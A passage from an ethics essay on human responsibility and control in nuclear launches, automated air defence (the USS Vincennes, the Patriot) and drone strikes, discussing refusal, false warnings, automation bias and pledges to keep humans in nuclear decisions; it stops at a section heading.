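A missileer might reasonably wonder whether refusing would achieve anything. A squadron has five control centres and 50 missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* confirms that a crew can send its vote to any missile in its squadron and that two different votes launch them. If nobody outside the squadron votes, an authorised launch fails only when at least four of the five crews do not turn their keys.

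Suppose each of the five crews refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The launch fails only if at least four refuse. The chance that all five refuse is r⁵, and the chance that exactly four refuse is 5(1 − r)r⁴. If r is 10%, these are 0.00001 and 0.00045, so the launch happens 99.95% of the time. If r is 50%, they are about 0.031 and 0.156, so the launch happens 81% of the time.

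A crew's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other four crews is willing to launch, which has a probability of 4(1 − r)r³.

| Chance that each crew refuses | Chance that the launch happens | Chance that one crew's choice decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 26% | 41% |

Either officer can prevent a crew's vote by not turning a key. A crew will therefore refuse 10% of the time if each officer independently refuses about 5% of the time, and 50% of the time if each refuses about 29% of the time.

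In the first row, a missileer has about one chance in 280 of stopping the launch. If each of the 50 missiles would kill 100,000 people, refusing a wrongful order would save about 18,000 lives on average, so she can't excuse going along by saying her choice is too small to matter. But she can't use the calculation to decide whether to refuse, because if the order is justified, her refusal has the same chance of blocking a launch that ought to happen.

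It is unrealistic to assume that the crews decide independently, because they have had the same training and receive the same message. If something about an order troubles one crew, it will probably trouble others, and they may all refuse or all comply. The calculation also leaves out the backups, including the president's submarines and bombers. According to Wiese, an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio even if every missileer in the complex is compromised. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that if one control centre at Warren, a base in Wyoming, fails, any of the other 14 can take over its missiles. If all 15 crews could vote on a launch, it would go ahead 99.95% of the time even if each crew refused half the time.

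If the aircraft would certainly launch the missiles anyway, the missileer's refusal saves nobody. She is then like one of Parfit's two gunmen, who each do wrong although either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Glover counted influencing other people among the reasons for refusing, but she is sealed in a capsule with a few minutes left and can do little to influence anyone except her partner, who can't vote without her.

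### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a nuclear missile launch officer. After class he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president." Richard Nixon was then in the middle of the Watergate scandal. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* quotes Hering as saying he had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force took him off the course, told him he did not need to know the answer, and eventually discharged him.

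Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) portrays the screening of missileers as a way to get rid of people who ask questions. The article is openly hostile to the programme, but the official account in Wiese also treats reluctance to turn the key as a reason to remove someone.

Hering wanted to know whether anybody checked the president's sanity. He did not need to check it himself, and the Air Force was right that no order would get through in time if every missileer needed proof. His concern is close to Estlund's condition for obedience, that a jailer can leave the question of guilt to the court because the court has honestly looked into it. A missileer can leave the question of sanity to others only if somebody is responsible for asking it. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger apparently saw that this safeguard was missing. He later said that in the last days of Nixon's presidency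 he had told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him, although he had no clear authority to do so.

Hering also asked at the right time, during training. A missileer with a valid order in front of her can almost never find out whether it is a good one, so her ignorance seems innocent. But she accepted a job in which she would have to act without knowing. If that was wrong, it was a benighting act in Holly Smith's sense, and she committed it in training, when refusing would have ended her career but not affected a war. This makes missileers more responsible than they seem if we consider only their few minutes in the capsule. It also counts against an air force that discharges people for raising the issue while there is still time to think about it.

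### What Kehler and Hyten said about illegal orders

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the question in November 2017, when Donald Trump was threatening North Korea. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes it as the first on the subject in more than four decades. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, testified that the military must follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, and that the usual tests of necessity and proportionality apply to nuclear weapons. He said that if he had doubts about an order, he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

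A few days later General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, told a security conference in Halifax, Canada, that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would say it was illegal. He said the president would then ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options together. Hyten pointed out that an officer who carries out an unlawful order can go to prison for life.

Hyten was probably right about most presidents, but his answer assumes that the president wants a lawful alternative. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate committee that a president could replace a commander who balked, or replace the Secretary of Defense. The president might not need to replace anyone, because on Blair's account the war room sends the order straight to the crews. The head of Strategic Command can object during the conference, but the launch can proceed without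 the commander's action. The Congressional Research Service says the president's military advisers are required to transmit and implement his order. It also cites Hyten's earlier remark that his job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch belonged to the president.

The generals' answer also covers only illegal orders. A president who retaliated against an attack that he reasonably believed to be real might well be acting lawfully, even if a computer fault had caused the warning. To prevent such a launch, somebody has to doubt the warning before the president gives the order.

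### Vasily Arkhipov in 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked down the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was stiflingly hot, its batteries were running down, and it had no contact with Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and to the political officer. The submarine then surfaced.

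Historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. The scene rests largely on Orlov's memory, and Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that it happened that way. Orlov described a conversation, although many retellings say that three officers had to consent and that Arkhipov alone voted no. In 1997, Arkhipov stressed a different moment, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns nearby. He thought the captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight.

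If Orlov's account is roughly right, Arkhipov was better placed to object than almost any missileer. Nobody in Moscow had ordered the submarine to fire, so he could object without defying his government, and his rank allowed him to argue with the captain, Savitsky. He knew very little about what was happening on the surface, but so did Savitsky. The two men also discussed whether to fire at all, whereas two missileers in a capsule have to agree only on whether the codes match.

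### False warnings and Stanislav Petrov

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon's war room and three other command centres showed nearly 1,500 Soviet missiles heading for the United States. According to The Royal Gazette, the military sent up fighters, ordered bomber crews to their aircraft and put missile crews on high alert. The warning came from a training scenario that had got into the live system. Officers realised this when they checked with the satellite and radar stations, which were detecting nothing. The missile crews could not have made that check, and if a launch order had followed, it would have carried valid codes.

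On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received data from a new system of warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile and then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust.

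Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. He could not have launched anything, and his report was only one of the things Soviet leaders would have considered. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person or system could have set off a launch, because the procedure required confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since the radars would have detected no missiles. But Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack in the autumn of 1983, and nobody knows how they would have responded to a report of incoming missiles that left them very little time to decide.

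Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he did so, which makes it a little misleading to say that he disobeyed. He admitted that he had been only about 50 percent sure of his judgment, so the consequences of each possible mistake matter a great deal. If he had dismissed a real attack, radar would have revealed the mistake within minutes, though the delay would have seriously reduced the Soviet Union's chances of responding, whereas confirming a false alarm might have led to a mistake that was never corrected. Guerrero's principle that uncertainty about harming others is a reason to hold back supports what he did.

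Petrov believed that his civilian training as an engineer had helped, and that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on. This may be unfair to them, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would have pushed any officer in his position towards confirming the attack.

### The letters of last resort

British submarine commanders may have to act on an order from a prime minister who is already dead. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. A commander opens the letter only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to act in their place. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks for this is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters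 unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so their contents are secret, but the choices are thought to be to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces, or to leave the decision to the commander.

An order to retaliate would be odd to obey, because the prime minister may have written it years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why, and nobody would be left to reconsider it. If the prime minister's letter leaves the choice to the commander, he can't plead that he was following orders. He would have to decide whether to kill perhaps millions of people on behalf of a country that may no longer exist. British submarines can fire without a code from ashore, so the decision would lie entirely with him and the officers whose cooperation he needs.

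### Whether crews ought to deliberate

The case for crews that do not deliberate rests on deterrence. An enemy who believes that missileers will stop to argue has a reason to risk a first strike. Missiles in silos are easy to find, and a crew that spends ten minutes thinking may have nothing left to launch. The crew also knows less than the president, so its deliberation would add delay but no information. On this view, a missileer does the most to prevent nuclear war by being someone who will obviously turn the key. The National Park Service's *Missileers* quotes a 1963 magazine article, according to which the Air Force needed an officer who would fire "in the chaos of nuclear combat—and not before."

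But deterrence can still work when many crews hesitate. In the calculation above, half the crews refuse on average and the squadron still launches four times out of five. No sensible government would attack the United States on those odds, particularly with American submarines at sea. A defender of strict obedience could answer that refusals might be correlated, so an enemy could hope for a day when nearly every crew refuses. That is possible, but it would be strange for an enemy to risk its own country on that hope.

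The deterrence argument is also about retaliation, but crews must obey orders to strike first too, and those may not be urgent. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, proposed removing first use and launch on warning from the president's options, and building a command system that could survive an attack and respond afterwards. Defenders of the present arrangement reply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning, because enough American forces would survive. If the president can wait, there is much less need for crews who act within minutes.

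The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it may be right to intend to retaliate, if the intention prevents an attack, and yet wrong to retaliate once deterrence has failed and the killing would achieve nothing. A thoughtful person will struggle to form an intention that she expects to have no good reason to carry out. The Air Force avoids this problem by selecting and training people who will not reconsider whether to retaliate. That policy might be justified if it prevents wars, but it would not make the retaliation right, and those who designed it would share responsibility for the retaliation with the missileers.

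Taken far enough, the argument favours replacing the crew with a machine, which would never hesitate. This possibility is now discussed outside philosophy too. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective.

### Promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions

Several governments have promised not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser pointed out in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never said so together before. The Congressional Research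 Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with the statement.

The United States, Britain and France have committed more broadly to maintaining human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia is not a party to either statement. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes from their statement does not mention human control.

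The main provision in American law is Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its statement that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." The wiki article *Nuclear command and control* describes this as a mandate, which seems too strong because the section is a statement of policy. Its title, as listed in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, includes the phrase "Sense of Congress."

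In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a stricter rule, which would prohibit the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

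A missileer who checks the codes and turns her key would satisfy the wording of Section 1638, because turning a key is a positive human action. The statement by Biden and Xi concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which belongs to the president, so a government could automate everything after his order, including her role, and still claim to comply. Keeping her still has some value, because a hacker or a faulty program would have to fool several people as well as the equipment. But if meaningful human control has to be informed, as DiNapoli proposes, her part in the launch falls well short of it.

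The president's control may be inadequate too, if he has only a few minutes and relies on software to know what is happening. Strategic Command already uses such software. In a speech published as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes its commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of interpreting vast streams of data. Kimball fears that the added speed will leave less room for human oversight of both the final decision and the plans behind it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

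Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. If a system had compared the satellite data with the angle of the sun, Petrov might not have had to decide whether the warning was real.

Of these commitments, only the promise by the United States, Britain and France clearly covers the warning stage, because it includes actions that inform a decision. It does not specify what a human must be able to do at that stage. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its systems with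 AI in mind. Such a review could check whether a duty officer today has what Petrov had: a second, independent source of data, enough knowledge of the system to distrust it, and superiors who will listen when he calls the alarm false.

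## Automated air defence: the USS Vincennes, the Patriot and trust in machines

Petrov was right to distrust his computer, but a crew can also err by ignoring a computer that is working properly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's system had tracked accurately. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the batteries' computers had classified as enemy missiles.

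### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

In the summer of 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked an American frigate, the Stark, by mistake the year before. American commanders had then received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airlines, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

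On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The captain, Will Rogers, headed for the boats at high speed, got permission to engage them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. During the fight his ship entered Iranian waters. At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai and flew towards the ship.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combination of radar, computers and weapons, with what the crew remembered and what they had said over the ship's circuits. The codes in the table are an aircraft transponder's replies to electronic queries. Any aircraft may reply in Mode III, while Mode II is reserved for military aircraft.

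| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, Mode III only | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Reported a Mode II code and an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him |
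| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet, climbing | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had been climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor.

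### How the crew came to see an attack

The report of an F-14 probably came from a signal that belonged to another aircraft. The sailor identifying aircraft selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost ninety seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but his device was still set to receive replies from the area around the airfield, because he had to move that setting by hand. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had replied, and that the atmospheric conditions that day had carried its signal to the ship. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s had used. The sailor also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member typed the label onto a large screen in front of the captain.

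Some 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the sailor who relayed information about aircraft began reporting that the airliner was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. By the end he was shouting. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the sailor was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the falling range and his listeners took it for the altitude. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missile hit it.

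The equipment made these mistakes easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, so officers had to read it on a smaller display. The large screens also showed the air corridor as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the middle of the corridor, so he thought it suspicious that this one was a little over three miles from the centre.

The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but on the military distress frequency they addressed them to an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14." On the civilian distress frequency they gave a course and speed, and Fogarty concluded that such warnings did not make clear to a pilot which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilot was busy with his climb and two air traffic controllers, and he was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency.

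Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of Fogarty's report that this was a matter for human judgment. The crew believed one signal that they had attached to the wrong aircraft and then stopped looking at the other data, so their mistake did not come from distrust of the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) wrongly states that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and uses the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct advice.

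### What Rogers and his officers could have known

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers really had less than one minute, once the aircraft was approaching 10 miles. For most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

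He relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him who had served aboard the ship for five years. The adviser passed on the reports that the aircraft was diving without checking the display in front of him. He explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Crist thought that a quick look would have shown him the reports were wrong, and that the adviser's last report might have been pivotal.

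Crowe disagreed about how much it mattered, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. So the false reports probably made a difference, though nobody can be sure.

Crowe also argued that the F-14 label was not decisive, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, much of the responsibility moves to whoever wrote the standing instruction that gave the assumed-hostile label to every aircraft taking off from Iran. Whoever wrote it had time to think about the more than a thousand commercial flights that crossed the Gulf each week, and Crist ordered a correction after the disaster.

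Rogers did seek approval from the commander of the American task force in the Gulf, who agreed that he could fire but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's report. As with the three approvals of the strike on the clinic, his approval looked like a further check but depended on the same mistake as the request.

Eighteen miles away, the crew of the frigate Sides were watching the same aircraft. One of them judged that it was an Iranian civilian flight, and another remembered that he and a colleague had reported this to an officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was no threat. His crew reached the right answer in time, though their task was easier because they were not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for them.

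FitzPatrick judges people by whether they could reasonably have done better. By that standard, the adviser, who only had to look down, seems more to blame than Rogers for what happened in the last minute. Rogers's more important choices came earlier. Almost half an hour passed between the shots at his helicopter and his own first shot. Fogarty and Crowe both thought he was right to fight the boats, two of which had turned towards the American ships. But a captain who fights beside a working airport can foresee that an airliner may fly over him, and Rogers could have assigned someone solely to identify civilian aircraft.

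### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to a psychologist's account of his long experience with the system, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve the shot, while in automatic mode the system can fire unless a person stops it. The crew is "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second, terms that DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop.

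During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and another's classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both batteries fired, killing the two men in the Tornado and the American pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

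The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the war. Its members judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which was the only task commanders had given it apart from defending itself. They blamed the shootings on complicated chains of failures, and thought there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. But they did identify several weaknesses:

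- The electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
- Batteries received little information from other radars and aircraft. A battery could be "very much alone," with a weak connection even to its own headquarters.
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

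According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. The board's public summary does not give the number of seconds a crew had to veto a launch. More time would not necessarily have helped, because crews had few other sources for checking the computer's classification.

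The two cases therefore call for different judgments. The Vincennes's crew misreported accurate information, whereas the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, as their training had prepared them to do. If either Patriot crew had hesitated over a real missile, people on the ground might have died, possibly including the crew themselves. The Patriot crews' ignorance looks fairly innocent. It is harder to excuse the officials who knew from exercises that the identification system failed and sent the batteries to war with it anyway.

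The board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably have helped in Iraq, but Rogers already had full control over the decision to fire, and he still shot down an airliner. More control helps only if people also have reliable information and time to use it.

### Why most alarms can be false

A crew that trusts its software may know that it is very accurate and still misjudge what an alarm means. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier is right 99% of the time, whether the track is hostile or friendly. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and the classifier raises an alarm for 99 of them. The other 99,900 are friendly, but it gets 1% of those wrong, which produces 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is true is

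99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%.

Ten out of eleven alarms are false even though the system is 99% accurate, because there are so many friendly tracks that the small share misclassified as hostile outnumbers all the hostile ones. An operator who hears the accuracy figure may naturally assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be right.

The proportions were even more lopsided in Iraq, where, according to the Defense Science Board, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Although the Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, they accounted for 18% of its eleven engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

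The same classifier's alarms would be much more reliable during a heavy missile attack, when the Patriot's automatic procedure made most sense. If half of all tracks were hostile, 99% of its alarms would be true. Whether an operator should trust an alarm therefore depends on the share of tracks that are hostile, and her commanders usually know more about that than she does. They also chose how many batteries to send and how automatic to make them. MIT Technology Review attributes the large number of batteries to flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength.

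A second check can help a great deal if it is independent. If another sensor is also right 99% of the time and makes its mistakes separately, it will confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms in the example but only 10 of the 999 false ones. An alarm that passes both checks is then about 91% likely to be true. If the second check only repeats the first, as when a commander approves a target relying only on the report of the crew asking to fire, the chance stays at 9%.

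The base rate is weaker evidence against Rogers than it may seem. Most aircraft over the Gulf were airliners, but he had to judge one that had left a partly military airfield during a battle and was flying towards his ship. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during fighting in April. The chance of an attack was higher than usual that morning, though nobody could have calculated it.

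### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, is called algorithm aversion. Armies have an interest in knowing which is more common, especially since American forces began using software to speed up their attacks on Iran in 2026.

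Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, described as either thoroughly tested or still being tested, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

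Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in machines.

That may be right, but changing an answer is not in itself a bias, and the figures include people who switched to the correct answer. In the practice rounds, participants got only 2.65 out of five pictures right on average, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing, and does not know that the advice is random too, has good reason to listen to an adviser.

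Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. This time they looked separately at the easier pictures, where a careful person could work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the others. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice.

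The researchers think the cadets' training made the difference but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years later, after AI had become much more familiar, and they had chosen a military career. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% during practice against the earlier group's 52%. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but probably not all.

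Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, and infer that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about four in nine of these offered advice from an AI, which gives about 524 rounds. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly every such round, including those in which the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI.

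Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when they were told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description barely affected the other participants. In the experiment it had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct, so the result is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. They call it good calibration, which it would be in ordinary life, but the cadets believed what an organisation told them about the adviser, as the Patriot crews had believed what the army told them about the software.

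Neither experiment put participants in charge of a weapon that would fire unless somebody stopped it, or had them work for months with a system that was nearly always right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. This makes sense, since checking seems pointless when it never finds a mistake. A manufacturer that improves a classifier can therefore make its rare mistakes more likely to get past the operator.

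If an army's procedures tell operators to trust a system more than they should, Kahn and colleagues blame the senior people who chose those procedures and do not count it as automation bias in the operator. On that view, "automation bias" poorly describes what happened in the Patriot batteries. A person can resist a bias by paying attention, but crews that rejected the Patriot's classification would have been going against their instructions.

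### Testing the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its builders.

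Some of what happened after the Vincennes disaster fits the idea. The Navy's leaders had worried that it would ruin the reputation of Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that blamed overwrought sailors for misreading the radar data. Fogarty's published report called the system's performance excellent.

But Rogers and his crew had plenty of control, so they were not simply taking the blame for a machine. Aegis did not choose the target or launch the missiles by itself. In the final two minutes, one sailor pressed a button more than twenty times to request a radar beam for the missiles, while the inexperienced officer who had to authorise it failed to complete the sequence. The tapes show that the crew had the airliner's correct altitude during this time.

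The crew also faced few consequences for the shooting. Crowe first said publicly that the aircraft was diving outside the air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, so the crew's mistakes at first became the official story and made the shooting look justified. Fogarty corrected the facts but found no negligence or culpable conduct, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The Navy disciplined nobody (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*) and later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

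Crist had given one officer an administrative censure, a private letter meant to instruct him without harming his career. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw even that. Crowe had recommended the withdrawal partly because he saw no culpability, and partly because the publicity made a private letter impossible. The second reason is odd, since it means that an officer's mistake may go uncorrected because it killed enough people to attract wide publicity.

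The Patriot crews come closer to Elish's description, because they had much less control. But the Defense Science Board did not blame them. It criticised the software, the displays, the training and the identification system, without naming anyone who had neglected them. The Vincennes inquiry had protected a machine by pointing to its crew, while this one spread the fault over so many institutions that no particular person had to answer for three deaths. Filler would call that a gap the institution itself had created, since somebody had the authority to repair the identification system and did not use it.

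The same can be said of the screens on the Vincennes. After the disaster, Crowe and the Secretary of Defense visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room. Crowe said that even their "inexperienced eyes" could see that the captain needed a way to pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between displays. He recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If two visitors could see the problem, the people who designed and tested the system could have seen it before the ship sailed.

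## Drone crews who watch their targets from far away

Captain Rogers never saw the airliner he shot down, and he had less than four minutes to decide what it was. Crews of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, sit thousands of miles from their targets but can watch the same people for hours through a drone's camera. In Uruzgan in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, long surveillance made American forces more confident that they were looking at enemies, and they killed civilians. Watching people for longer may still make such mistakes rarer overall.

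### Who can stop a strike

The drone's pilot sits beside a sensor operator, who works the camera. An intelligence coordinator handles messages between them and the analysts outside. As Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains, analysts at other bases watch the same video, and an air controller with or near the ground unit links the drone crew to the ground commander. When a drone is supporting soldiers on the ground, the work divides roughly like this:

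| Person | Part in the strike | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander | Judges that the target is hostile and requests fire | Can withdraw the request |
| Air controller | Clears the aircraft to attack | Can call off the attack |
| Pilot | Releases the weapon | Can decline to fire |
| Sensor operator | Guides the missile with a laser | Can object, and can steer the missile away in flight |
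| Analysts ("screeners") | Report what they see on the video | Can only report |
| Lawyer | Advises the commander | Can only advise |

A pilot can decline to fire without showing that the order was unlawful. She can say that she has lost sight of the target or can't identify it, which is much safer than accusing a commander of a crime. After launch, a Hellfire, the missile these drones usually carry, may take 20 or 30 seconds to arrive, and in that time the sensor operator can steer it to empty ground by moving the laser. Although the screeners' whole job is to study the picture, they have less influence because they depend on the crew to pass on what they see.

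### The convoy in Uruzgan

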